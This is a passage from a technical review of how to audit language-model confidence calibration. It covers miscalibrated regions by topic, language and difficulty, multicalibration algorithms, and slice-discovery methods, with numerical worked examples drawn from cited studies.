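| Expert | 43%, 0.43 | 35%, 0.49 | 69%, 0.20 |

GPT-4o was more accurate on college biology than on high-school physics, so a region called "college questions" would mix answers that need a large correction with answers that need almost none. Calibration error rises as accuracy falls because stated confidence stays high everywhere. Xu and colleagues found that the models' confidence varied less with difficulty than people's does.

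They also tried a prompt that asked the model how many of ten questions it would get right, without asking for the answers. GPT-4o's calibration error on expert chemistry fell from 0.49 to 0.16. But on college biology, Claude 3 Sonnet's error rose from 0.04 to 0.17 and Llama-3-70B's from 0.01 to 0.17. The prompt mainly lowered confidence everywhere, which helps in hard regions and hurts in easy ones.

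### Obscure people and works

Models tend to be more overconfident about people and things that few sources mention. In their study of birth dates, Chen and colleagues sorted people by popularity as well as nationality, measuring popularity by how many Wikipedia pages link to each person. Confidence matched accuracy better for popular people than for obscure ones. When they pooled birth dates with questions about company founders and composers, the popular groups tended to lie on the underconfident side of the average curve and the obscure groups on the overconfident side. The birth-date results measure agreement among Mistral-7B's repeated answers, so they don't show how large the effect is in the stated confidence of current models. Popularity is still a practical way to choose regions to check, because an auditor can look it up before the model answers.

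### Language

In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured token probability in eight families of open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on a version of MMLU translated by people into 14 languages. LLaMA3 had a calibration error of 0.05 in English and an average of 0.23 in the other languages, where it was underconfident. Aya, a model built for many languages, was overconfident in every language tested, with an error of 0.21 in English and 0.27 elsewhere. Lowering confidence outside English would therefore improve Aya's calibration but worsen LLaMA3's.

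Qwen3, whose training text covered 119 languages, had similar calibration error in English (0.12) and other languages (0.14). Olmo3's error was slightly higher in English than in other languages. Low accuracy did not always mean poor calibration. LLaMA3 got only 27% of the Yoruba questions right, little better than guessing among four options, but its calibration error on them was 0.08.

Some of LLaMA3's underconfidence may come from how it was measured. In Arabic, the model's accuracy was 38% and its calibration error was 0.33. If all of that error were underconfidence, its average confidence would be about 5%, far below the 25% chance that a blind guess is right. The model probably assigned much of its probability to words other than the answer letters. Zhou and colleagues report that the language gap persists under other scoring methods, but the size of the gap could well depend on the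 method.

### Questions the model cannot answer

If a question rests on a false premise, any confidence in a direct answer is overconfidence. Other questions have a correct answer that the model has no way of knowing, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave fifteen models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5, a private multiple-choice test of stated confidence called ConfidenceBench. Fifty of its 200 questions have answers that the models cannot know. The rest cover spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic and the recall of single words from well-known books.

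On the unknowable questions, the stronger models usually stated 25% confidence, the chance of guessing correctly among four options. They were right far more often, so they were underconfident. The wording of the options may have hinted at some answers, although a human volunteer got only 28% right. With 50 questions, the standard error of a measured accuracy can reach seven percentage points, and running the same questions three times does little to reduce it.

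The other regions differed by model. Nearly all the models were accurate and well calibrated on arithmetic. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on spatial reasoning and word recall. Flash-Lite's Brier score was 0.367, compared with 0.103 for Opus 4.6. A model that guessed at random and always stated 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five of the fifteen models did worse. Flash-Lite also did worse than the older Gemini 2.5 models, so an auditor can't assume a newer release has smaller gaps.

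On the word-recall questions, OpenAI's models and the Gemini 2.5 models often declined to quote from a book for copyright reasons. The benchmark scores each refusal as a random answer at 25% confidence. These random answers have no gap between confidence and accuracy on average, so including them makes the measured gap smaller than the gap on the questions the models actually answered.

### Long tasks

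An agent is a model that carries out a task through many actions. The auditor has to decide whether the agent's stated confidence refers to the next step or to the whole task, because small gaps between confidence and accuracy accumulate over many steps. Suppose a task has twenty steps, each with an independent 95% chance of success, and one failure ruins it. The chance of finishing is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. An agent that gave each step a 98% chance of success would expect to finish 67% of the time. It would be overconfident by three percentage points on each step and 31 on the whole task. Real agents repair some of their mistakes, so the auditor needs to measure success on whole tasks directly.

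Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, studied a simpler version of an agent's decision whether to attempt a problem or hand it to a stronger system. They tested open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on single mathematics and science questions, so their figures don't carry over directly to tasks that take hours. Before training, the models tended to attempt questions they could not solve.

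After one kind of training, Qwen3-4B chose to attempt 82.4% of the mathematics questions and could solve 81.8%, counting a question as solvable if one of five attempts succeeded. The two rates almost match, but only 79.0% of the model's decisions to attempt or delegate were correct, fewer than if it had attempted every question. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct decisions raised this figure to 87.8%. Training only on the labels "solve" and "delegate" reduced Qwen3-4B's performance on mathematics, the ability it was supposed to assess, to 13% of its original level.

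### What multicalibration requires

An auditor can correct regions one at a time if they don't overlap. But a question in Spanish about a drug interaction belongs to both a language region and a topic region, and correcting confidence in one changes the gap between confidence and accuracy in the other. Multicalibration handles this overlap by requiring calibration in all the chosen regions at once. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) proposed multicalibration as a protection against discrimination in predictions about people. The paper proved that, for any collection of large groups, some predictor approximately meets the requirement and is only slightly more complex than a description of the groups.

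Let f be the confidence in an answer and y its mark, 1 if right and 0 if wrong. For every region g and every confidence level p, multicalibration requires that

average of (f − y) over the answers in g with f = p is 0.

A weaker condition, called group-conditional unbiasedness, requires only that the average gap over the whole region be zero, so errors at different confidence levels can cancel out.

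In practice, the match is only approximate. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) allows a region's average squared gap to be as large as α divided by the region's share of all answers, where α is a tolerance the auditor sets. With α = 0.0005, a region with half of the answers can have an average squared gap of 0.001, or about 3 points. A region with 1% of the answers can have 0.05, or about 22 points. A small region can therefore pass the test with a gap large enough to matter to people who ask questions in that region.

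### The correction loop

The standard algorithm repeatedly finds the worst combination of region and confidence level and corrects it:

1. Round every confidence to a grid, such as multiples of 10%.
2. For each combination of region and level, square the gap and multiply it by the share of all answers in that combination.
3. Take the combination with the largest result, and shift its confidence to its measured accuracy.
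4. Round again, and repeat until every region is within the tolerance.

Each shift lowers the squared error on the answers used for fitting. If a set of answers all have confidence p and accuracy a, their average squared error is

a(1 − a) + (p − a)².

The first part depends only on accuracy, so changing the confidence from p to a removes only the second part. If the set holds a share w of all answers, the Brier score falls by w(p − a)². In the invented drug example, interaction questions are half of the answers and have a gap of 10 points, so correcting them lowers the score by 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.005. The score can't fall below zero, so the loop must eventually stop. Rounding undoes a little of each improvement, and *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) identifies this repeated rounding as one reason practical algorithms are hard to design.

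### Correcting topic and language together

Suppose each of the two topics in the 1,000 drug questions has 250 questions in English and 250 in Spanish. The model's stated confidence is still 80% on every question. An auditor first shifts the confidence for each topic to match its accuracy, 70% for interactions and 90% for names. The average confidence in each language is still 80%, but accuracy is 86.5% in English and 73.5% in Spanish, so she then adds 6.5 points to the confidence of every English answer and subtracts 6.5 from that of every Spanish one.

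| Questions | Accuracy | Stated | After topic correction | After language correction | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactions, English | 78% | 80% | 70% | 76.5% | −1.5 points |
| Interactions, Spanish | 62% | 80% | 70% | 63.5% | +1.5 points |
| Names, English | 95% | 80% | 90% | 96.5% | +1.5 points |
| Names, Spanish | 85% | 80% | 90% | 83.5% | −1.5 points |

Both topics and both languages now have an average gap of zero, but every cell is still off by 1.5 points. This is because the language correction assumed that the model does 13 points better in English on both topics, when it does 16 points better on interactions and 10 points better on names. The Brier score fell from 0.16 to 0.15 with the first correction and to about 0.1458 with the second. It would be 0.1456 if every cell were exactly right.

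These corrections achieve group-conditional unbiasedness but not full multicalibration, which also requires unbiasedness at each confidence level within a group. After the topic correction, the English answers at 70% are all about interactions, and 78% of them are right. The full loop would move these answers to 78% and, with a fine enough grid, would likewise correct the other three cells. It can do this only because the two topics now have different confidence levels. A coarse grid or a loose tolerance would leave gaps of this size uncorrected.

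The language correction doesn't disturb the topic correction here because each topic's questions are half English and half Spanish. If most interaction questions were in Spanish, lowering confidence on Spanish questions would make the model underconfident on interactions, and the loop would have to correct that topic again.

### Why small regions overfit

The proof that each step lowers squared error applies to the answers the auditor has already marked. On new answers, a correction can increase the error because it moves confidence to the region's measured accuracy instead of its true accuracy. If the true accuracy is a, the measured accuracy over n answers has an average squared error of a(1 − a)/n. A correction therefore helps on average only if the squared gap between confidence and true accuracy is larger than a(1 − a)/n. At a true accuracy of 70%, correcting a 10-point gap helps on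 average with more than 21 answers, a 5-point gap with more than 84, and a 2-point gap with more than 525.

The loop makes the problem worse by searching for the largest discrepancy. Twenty regions and eleven confidence levels give 220 combinations, and some will show a sizeable gap by luck even if the model is perfectly calibrated. Weighting by size gives some protection, but a long enough run will start correcting noise.

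Detommaso and colleagues changed the algorithm to limit this. Their version corrects all answers in a region above or below a given confidence, instead of only those at one level, so each correction uses more data. It fits a smooth curve to these answers instead of shifting all their confidences by the same amount. It also stops when the next set of answers to correct is too small, or when the squared error on separate validation answers stops falling.

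### Tests on language models

Detommaso and colleagues tested both versions on four small open models. They measured confidence with the true-or-false check, not with stated confidence. They formed regions in two ways. In the first, they converted each prompt into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning and grouped prompts with similar lists. In the second, they asked a language model yes-or-no questions about each prompt, such as whether it concerned mathematics or required high-school knowledge. The second method gives regions that people can understand and extend, but it requires extra computation and time for every new question, and the accuracy of the labels depends on the model that assigns them.

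The table gives their results for some MMLU subjects, using regions from the yes-or-no method. Each figure is the square root of the average squared gap, in points. The "single curve" is an ordinary correction that ignores regions.

| Subject | Uncorrected | Single curve | Original loop | Modified loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 42 | 15 | 27 | 14 |
| Security | 39 | 19 | 29 | 15 |
| Law | 36 | 10 | 21 | 9 |
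| Religion | 30 | 26 | 28 | 25 |
| Medicine | 25 | 8 | 14 | 8 |
| Miscellaneous | 16 | 18 | 14 | 17 |

The original loop did worse than the single curve in most of these subjects, which is consistent with overfitting. The modified loop beat the single curve in all sixteen subjects that Detommaso and colleagues measured, but usually by very little. Most of the improvement came from correcting a general error unrelated to the regions.

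### When ordinary calibration is enough

Given results like these, correcting by region may not be worth the trouble. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) argued this in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* after running multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on tabular, image and text data, with 10 to 20 overlapping groups in each dataset. On the tabular data, simple neural networks were already well calibrated within groups, and the algorithms did not improve the worst group. In other tests, ordinary methods such as Platt scaling, which fits a single curve from the old confidence to the corrected one, sometimes did nearly as well as the multicalibration algorithms. The ordinary methods need no tuning, while the multicalibration algorithms were very sensitive to their settings.

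Hansen and colleagues note, as an exception, that multicalibration can help models that are poorly calibrated to begin with, as well as large vision and language models, though their largest language model had 90 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The theory behind their main result also fits chatbots poorly. Under that theory, training a predictor to minimize its error on a dataset may calibrate it within the groups in that dataset, but developers have not usually trained a chatbot's stated percentages on the auditor's questions.

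A single curve can correct regions with different accuracies only if the model's stated confidence also differs between them. If a model states 75% on drug interactions and 95% on drug names, and its accuracies are 70% and 90%, one curve can correct both. If it states 80% on both, one curve can't, because it would have to map 80% to two different values. This problem is especially likely with stated confidence because models tend to state the same few numbers.

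Chen and colleagues directly compared correcting stated confidence with a single curve and with a separate curve for each region, using a decision tree to divide the questions into regions. For Mistral-7B's answers about who composed a piece of music, the single curve gave a Brier score of 0.171 and the separate curves gave 0.133 (both halved here to match the definition used earlier). The single curve removed almost all of the calibration loss but left a grouping loss of at least 0.046, which the separate curves cut to 0.004. On birth dates and company founders, the separate curves lowered the Brier score by only about 0.001. They also gave no advantage in further tests of a different model on open-ended questions.

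Tests on other kinds of score show that the choice of algorithm and the amount of data also matter. *MCGrad* (2025) replaces the simple loop with repeated rounds of decision trees. This method beat Platt scaling on 24 of 27 prediction models in live tests. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) applied the method to scores from language models that judge other models' answers, and it beat two single-curve methods on all 14 combinations of dataset and bias. The modified loop of Detommaso and colleagues failed to beat those two methods in some cases, mostly on the two smallest datasets.

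Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, found a clearer benefit from using topics as regions than Detommaso and colleagues had. They corrected a reliability score for answers from Qwen3-8B. The score can come from a separate judge model or from token probabilities, so the result doesn't directly concern the confidence a chatbot states to its user. They also formed regions from the model's written reasoning, by having another model judge, for example, whether the reasoning expressed uncertainty or considered several plausible answers. These are the Brier scores on new answers.

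| Correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Same for all answers | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| By topic | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| By features of the reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| By both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

The ordinary correction again brought most of the improvement, but correcting by topic lowered the squared error by a further 0.010 on MMLU and 0.034 on PopQA. This is equivalent to removing a gap of 10 points from every answer on MMLU and 18 points from every answer on PopQA. An auditor can therefore start with a single curve and keep a regional correction only if it lowers the squared error on answers that were not used to fit either correction.

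On three of the four tests, the features of the reasoning helped more than the topic did. Fedorova and colleagues show why with 87 answers about computer security, all with scores between 70% and 80% after the topic correction. The average score was 76.1% and the accuracy 74.7%, so the region looked well calibrated. But only half of the 34 answers whose reasoning included several plausible options were right, compared with 91% of the other 53.

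## Finding regions nobody has named

The computer-security answers looked well calibrated until Fedorova and colleagues separated those whose reasoning included several plausible options. They found the problem because someone had thought to check that feature. Other methods search the marked answers for problem regions without needing a list of features to check. Most were designed for image and text classifiers and look for high error rates, so an auditor has to adapt them to look for miscalibrated confidence.

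Nearly all of these methods work on an embedding, a list of numbers computed from an input so that inputs with similar meanings get similar lists.

### Clustering the errors

Slice discovery is the automatic search for coherent groups of inputs on which a model does badly. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes how some classifiers trained to find collapsed lungs in chest X-rays relied on the chest drain that doctors insert as treatment. These classifiers often made errors on patients without a drain, for whom a missed diagnosis could be fatal. Hospital data may not record which X-rays show a drain, in which case nobody could find this group by filtering the records.

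Domino looks for such groups in three steps:

1. Embed every input with a model trained on paired inputs and text, so that a picture and a phrase describing it get similar lists of numbers.
2. Fit a mixture model, which divides the inputs into clusters. Each cluster has a typical embedding, a typical mix of correct labels and a typical mix of predictions.
3. Average the embeddings in each cluster, subtract the average for the cluster's most common class, and return the closest of several thousand candidate phrases.

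For an input with embedding z, correct label y and prediction ŷ, the fit to cluster j is

shareⱼ × N(z; μⱼ, Σⱼ) × Pⱼ(y)^γ × Pⱼ(ŷ)^γ

N is a bell-shaped density centered on the cluster's typical embedding μⱼ. The exponent γ controls how much the label and the prediction matter compared with the content. If γ is 0, the model clusters by content alone. If γ is very large, each cluster collects one type of error, such as all the missed collapsed lungs, and its members may have nothing else in common.

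Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 cases in which they knew which group the classifier did badly on. The cases included photographs, X-rays and recordings of brain activity, but not text. Domino identified the group in 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. Some of the classifiers may have had other weak groups, and finding one of those counted as a failure, so the true success rate could be higher. On photographs, the phrase Domino ranked first was the group's name or a synonym in 35 to 41% of cases, depending on the kind of weakness.

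When the weakness came from a misleading correlation, as with the chest drains, simply sorting inputs by correct label and prediction worked better than the mixture model. On photographs, using the internal activations of the classifier under test as the embedding did nearly 15 points worse than using embeddings from separate models.

Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, search for coherent groups more directly. They link each input to its nearest neighbors in the embedding, then look for a set of limited size that maximizes total loss plus λ times the number of links inside the set, where λ controls how much coherence matters. On Domino's own benchmark, they measured what share of each method's ten top-ranked inputs belonged to the true group. This share rose from 36% to 47% for misleading correlations and from 53% to 61% for rare groups.

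### From errors to confidence gaps

Yu and colleagues' method accepts any measure of loss, so the loss can be replaced with the residual, though this change alone may not be enough. The residual is the model's confidence minus 1 if the answer is right, or minus 0 if it is wrong. In the invented drug example, where the model always states 80%, each right answer has a residual of −0.2 and each wrong one +0.8. The average residual over a region is its confidence gap.

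However, a search for high residuals can just collect wrong answers. If an auditor asks for a region of 100 of the 1,000 drug answers and gives little weight to coherence, the search can return 100 of the 200 wrong ones. A mixture model that groups similar residuals has the same problem. Such regions break the earlier rule that an observer must be able to recognize a region before marking the answers.

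The auditor can avoid this by using the marks only to fit the regions. She then assigns questions to regions by their embeddings alone, which means dropping the last two factors in Domino's formula. She measures the average residual on answers she did not use for fitting. She can also use the model's stated confidence to assign questions, because she knows it before marking the answer.

She also has to search for both high and low average residuals, since a low average means the model is underconfident. The veterinary questions would no longer stand out, because their residuals average zero.

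### Splitting answers that share a confidence level

Another way to keep confidence separate from accuracy is to compare only answers with about the same confidence. Perez-Lebel and colleagues use this to estimate the grouping loss, the part of the Brier score that comes from answers with the same confidence having different chances of being right. Their procedure uses decision trees, which divide data by a series of yes-or-no tests:

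1. Sort the answers into bins by confidence.
2. In each bin, use half of the answers to fit a tree that predicts from the embedding which answers are right. Each test asks whether one number in the embedding is above some threshold.
3. Use the other half to measure accuracy in each of the tree's final groups, called leaves.
4. Average the squared differences between the accuracy of the leaves and that of the whole bin, weighting each leaf by its size, and subtract the amounts that chance and binning would produce.

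The correction for chance can be large when leaves contain few answers. Suppose a tree divides the answers at 80% confidence into two leaves, and 50 answers from the second half of the data fall into each, with accuracies of 70% and 90%. The average squared difference is 0.01, and the correction removes 0.0014 of it. With only ten answers in each leaf, seven right in one and nine in the other, the correction removes 0.0082, so 0.0018 remains. Perez-Lebel and colleagues suggest about a dozen answers per leaf. In their main image tests, they allowed at most one leaf for every 30 answers in a bin.

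The correction for binning is needed because a bin from 70% to 80% contains answers at 71% and at 79%, which should differ in accuracy. A tree that separates them has only split the answers by confidence. Stated confidence is easier to bin because models repeat a few numbers, so an auditor can give each common number its own bin.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues applied the method to 15 image classifiers, using 30,000 pictures of objects depicted as paintings, toys, tattoos and so on. Most had substantial grouping loss, even after a standard correction that used only the confidence score. After the correction, ConvNeXt Tiny was calibrated overall, but strongly overconfident in one part of the embedding and underconfident in another. The trees found little or no grouping loss on ordinary photographs. When the language model BART classified questions, they found none on the five topics used in its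 fine-tuning, but some on five new topics.

Each test uses a single number from the embedding, so a tree can miss regions with complicated boundaries. When it does find a region, a reader can't tell from a rule such as "number 312 is above 0.4" what kind of questions the region contains. The boundaries are also abrupt, so two nearly identical questions can fall into different leaves and receive different corrections.

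### The miscalibration field

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace these boundaries with a weighted average, which gives a gap for every point in the embedding. They call the result a miscalibration field. To estimate the gap for a new question, they average the residuals of marked answers and give more weight to nearby ones:

gap = Σ wᵢ × (confidenceᵢ − markᵢ) / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(−dᵢ² / σ²)

The mark is again 1 or 0, and dᵢ is the distance from the new question to marked question i. (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar subtract confidence from the mark, so their signs are reversed.) The bandwidth σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. A marked question's weight is 0.78 at distance σ/2, 0.37 at σ, and 0.02 at 2σ.

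Suppose a pharmacist asks about a blood thinner and a painkiller, and the model has stated 80% confidence on all the similar questions. It got 13 of 20 marked questions right at distance σ/2, an average residual of +0.15, and 16 of 20 right at distance σ, an average residual of 0. With weights of 0.78 and 0.37 for the two distances, the estimated gap is (0.78 × 0.15) / (0.78 + 0.37), or about +10 points.

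The result depends on which questions count as close. An ordinary embedding groups questions by meaning, but two questions with similar meanings can have opposite gaps, which cancel out. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore train a small neural network to rearrange the embedding so as to maximize the average squared gap across the marked answers. In the drug example, neighborhoods that mix interaction and name questions equally have a gap of zero and add nothing to this average. Separating the two topics gives gaps of +10 and −10 points, so the average squared gap is 0.1² = 0.01.

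The network could get a much higher score by moving every marked answer far from all the others. Each answer would then be its own neighborhood, and its estimated gap would be its own residual. The score would be 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16, sixteen times the legitimate score, but the field would be useless for new questions.

To prevent this, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar add up the weights around each answer and penalize any total below 20. The penalty is λ times the squared shortfall. An isolated answer has a total of about 1, from itself, so its penalty is 19² × λ = 361λ. With λ = 0.0001, this is 0.036, less than the 0.16 gained by cheating. With λ = 0.001, it is 0.36, which outweighs the gain. This agrees roughly with tests on artificial data, where small bandwidths gave unstable results at λ of 0.0001 or less and worked best between 0.001 and 0.01.

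σ and λ are hard to choose because nobody knows the true gaps. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar subtract the estimated gap from the confidence of each answer in a separate validation set and keep the settings that give the lowest Brier score. This works because the true average residual is the correction that minimizes squared error.

On artificial data, they could compare the estimates with the truth. In a test with three clusters whose errors canceled overall, the estimated field had a correlation of 0.95 with the true one. In a second set of tests, the gap rose and fell in waves across the inputs. Choosing settings by Brier score usually gave nearly the same correlation as the best settings, with a median loss of 0.008. But the method can fail badly when the gaps are weak. The loss reached 0.56 when they were weakest.

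### Results for 48 pairs of models and tests

The 48 pairs mentioned earlier match each of twelve base models with each of four datasets. The models come from the Qwen, Ministral, Llama and Gemma families and have 1 to 14 billion parameters. Three of the datasets are the multiple-choice tests MMLU, MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA (medical questions). The fourth, HH-RLHF, records which of two chatbot responses people preferred.

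All the results are based on token probabilities, and no model stated its confidence in words or numbers. On the three multiple-choice tests, confidence was the probability of the model's chosen letter, rescaled so that the probabilities of all the answer letters added up to 1. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar preferred base models to chat models partly because base models' probabilities span a wider range, which makes gaps easier to study. The formula would also work with stated confidence, but these results don't show whether it would find similar regions.

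For each of the 48 pairs, they defined an overconfident region, where the estimated gap was above +5 points, and an underconfident one, where it was below −5. They then measured calibration error in each region on test answers, using a version of ECE that replaces bins with a smooth average. The table breaks down the 18 pairs where the worse region's error exceeded the overall error by at least 0.06.

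| Dataset | Models with an excess of at least 0.06 | Share of test cases in the worst region, for those models |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 7 of 12 | 11% to 48% |
| MMLU | 6 of 12 | 5% to 41% |
| MedMCQA | 3 of 12 | 39% to 42% |
| MMLU-Pro | 2 of 12 | 0.7% and 35% |

The main text by Kobalczyk and van der Schaar gives the average region size of 41% mentioned earlier, but the figures in their appendix for the same 18 pairs average about 26%. That is still a large share, but region sizes vary widely. The smallest region, for Gemma-3-1B on MMLU-Pro, contains 0.7% of the test set, or about eight questions.

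For the seven HH-RLHF pairs, confidence is instead the probability that people preferred the first response. A positive gap means that the model favored the first response too strongly, and a negative gap means that it favored the second too strongly. A model that was too sure of all its choices would therefore produce both kinds of region. This may account for part of the contrast, but it can't explain all of it, because Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found that inputs with similar confidence could belong to different regions.

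When Kobalczyk and van der Schaar averaged residuals over the models' original internal activations, they mostly found general overconfidence, and the worst region had a higher error than the whole test set in 58% of pairs. Using a learned rearrangement of the embedding raised this to 80%. In several model families, the gap varied more across the embedding in larger models. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest that abilities may improve unevenly as models grow.

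The learned regions are harder to describe than clusters of similar questions. For Qwen3-8B on MMLU-Pro, each region mixed questions from different subjects, so sorting questions by subject would not have revealed the regions. The method also needs far more data than most audits collect. The datasets had between about 12,000 and 193,000 marked answers, of which 80% were used for training.

### Correcting confidence locally

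The estimated gap can also be used to correct a model's confidence. Simple subtraction could push the result below 0 or above 1, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar use a formula that slows down near the ends. For a positive gap,

corrected confidence = confidence × (1 − tanh(α × gap))

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1, and α is a strength chosen on the validation set. With α = 1, a confidence of 80% and a gap of +10 points become 72%. For a negative gap, a matching formula moves confidence towards 100%.

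They compared this correction with two standard single-curve methods. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of every confidence by the same number T, chosen to fit the marked answers. With T = 2, 80% becomes 67% and 95% becomes 81%. Isotonic regression maps old confidence to new with a step function that never decreases, so it can make different corrections at different levels but never reverses the order of two answers.

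On average across the twelve models, both standard methods improved calibration on the full test sets. Their effect was less consistent within the regions, and they often worsened calibration on answers that had been well calibrated. The local correction reduced error in both the overconfident and the underconfident regions without worsening calibration on the well-calibrated answers. Its advantage over isotonic regression in the worst region was larger when the estimated gap varied more across the test set.

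This comparison somewhat favors the local correction, because the same field defined the regions and supplied the corrections. But the test answers were new, so the result shows that the estimated gaps carried over to them.

### Searching when marking is expensive

All these methods require a large set of answers that someone has already marked. If each answer takes an expert ten minutes to mark, an auditor may be able to get only a few hundred marked, and has to choose which ones.

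*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) was the first paper to automate this choice. Unknown unknowns are wrong predictions that a model makes with high confidence. The paper's method assumes that these errors cluster and that the available features can distinguish the clusters. If either assumption fails, the method does no better than checking answers at random.

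The method first divides the confident predictions into groups with similar features and similar confidence. A short rule describes each group, such as the presence of one word and the absence of another. The method then treats the groups like slot machines with unknown payouts, which is why this kind of algorithm is called a bandit. After checking one prediction from each group, it repeatedly picks the group with the highest sum of average reward so far and a bonus that is larger for groups with few checks. Each error found earns one point, minus a penalty for the effort of checking.

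As the search checks more of a group's predictions, earlier rewards become less informative about those that remain, so the search gives them less weight. If 40 predictions remained in a group when the search found an error and 30 remain now, the reward for that error has a weight of 30/40, or 0.75.

In one test, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a classifier on black dogs and on cats of other colors, and it misclassified pale dogs as cats. Their bandit search checked groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs often, and checked white cats, which were in the training data, much less. The search collected more reward than the alternatives on three of four datasets, and slightly less than one alternative on the fourth, Amazon reviews.

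The search counts every error above 65% confidence, including those a calibrated model would make. An auditor looking for overconfidence could use the residual as the reward instead. At 90% confidence, the reward would then be 0.9 for a wrong answer and −0.1 for a right one, so a group with one error in ten would average zero. To find underconfidence, she would reverse the signs.

A bandit may also use its whole budget on one large group of similar errors. As Maurer and Bennette describe, Bansal and Weld proposed a coverage-based reward in 2018 to encourage a wider search. For every prediction in the test set, it multiplies the model's confidence by the similarity to the nearest error found so far, and adds up the results. The flaw is that an error can earn a high reward for being near confident predictions, even if the model had low confidence in the erroneous prediction itself. On all four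 datasets they tried, Maurer and Bennette showed that checking the least confident predictions first earned more of this reward than the search designed to maximize it.

Their alternative gives each error a reward of log(1/(1 − confidence)), which is 3.0 for an error at 95% confidence and 1.2 for one at 70%. To keep the search spread out, it subtracts the average distance from all predictions to the nearest known error. They measure success by dividing the number of errors found by the number expected from the model's confidence. If an auditor checks 100 answers with an average confidence of 90%, she should expect ten errors, so finding 18 gives a ratio of 1.8.

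With a budget of 100 checks, the median ratio on the cat and dog images was 1.2 times the coverage-based search's and 1.6 times the bandit's. On two sets of film-related sentences, where overconfidence was greatest just above the 65% threshold, all the methods did about equally well.

Some searches use clues available before anyone marks an answer. In *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020) measured how much they had to alter an image before the classifier changed its prediction. They checked the images that needed less alteration than others with similar confidence, and found more errors than the confidence implied, even after correcting it with temperature scaling. They caution that such an excess in a targeted search suggests overconfidence but does not prove it, because the checked images are not a random sample. *FALCON-Discover*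 (2026) combines confidence, stability under small changes, and how well nearby training data support the prediction. It works only for classifiers with two possible outputs.

### Asking which errors belong together

Experts can also spend their time grouping errors instead of finding them. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GPT-5 wrongly answering that Montreal is further north than London and that someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go south. A person might suspect that the model treats cold places as northern. In active slice discovery, a program proposes such examples and a person says whether they belong to the same group. The program learns from each reply and chooses the next example, often the one it is least certain about.

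Zhang and colleagues tested this on online comments labeled for toxicity, using the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B as the embedding. People had already defined the groups, such as comments mentioning women or Christians. A few hundred labels were enough to recognize these identity groups accurately. Groups defined by readers' reactions, such as disagreement, were harder to recognize, probably because their comments share fewer words. The best classifier for the "disagree" group reached 85.8% accuracy with 250 labels out of a possible 12,504.

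That accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how common the group is. If one comment in five belonged to it, a program that always answered "no" would score 80%. The experiment also didn't measure confidence or show that the model did badly on these groups. The labeling method is still useful for a miscalibration map. Once an auditor suspects that a model is miscalibrated on some kind of question, a few hundred judgments may be enough to train a program that finds the rest, and she can then measure the gap between confidence and accuracy on all of them.

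### Weaknesses described by a language model

Language models can also propose the description. *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data* (Lippmann, Spaan and Yang, 2024) compared people with GPT-3.5 at explaining the confident errors of two smaller models, BERT and Llama 2 7B. Many of the errors came from small deliberate changes to the text. After "haphazard" was changed to "thoughtless" in one film review, the classifier misjudged the review. GPT-3.5 suggested that the new adjective changed the perception of the director's skill. The next step was to guess at a different weakness that had not appeared yet, and to write new examples of both weaknesses for retraining.

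Retraining on GPT-3.5's examples reduced the number of confident errors by 22%, compared with 16% for examples written by people, and GPT-3.5 cost less than a tenth as much. This shows the examples were useful for training, but not that the explanations were correct, because extra examples could help even if the stated reason for the original error was wrong.

Lippmann and colleagues used confidence to select which errors to explain, but they counted errors above a confidence threshold instead of comparing confidence with accuracy. Other methods that produce descriptions also start from errors. *CASPER* (2026) reviews several of them, including LADDER, which retrieves sentences that point to the attributes behind a classifier's mistakes.

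A language model that compares wrong answers with right ones will describe what makes questions difficult, which is different from what makes a model overconfident. To get a description of overconfidence, an auditor could show it questions from inside an overconfident region and questions from outside with the same stated confidence, and ask how the two sets differ. Another model could then identify new questions that fit the description, and the auditor could measure the gap between stated confidence and accuracy on those questions.

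Fedorova and colleagues did something close to that last step when they had another model judge features of the reasoning. People chose those features, so every group had a description from the start. The regions in a miscalibration field have no description until someone examines the questions inside them.

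## Checking that a region is real and can be described

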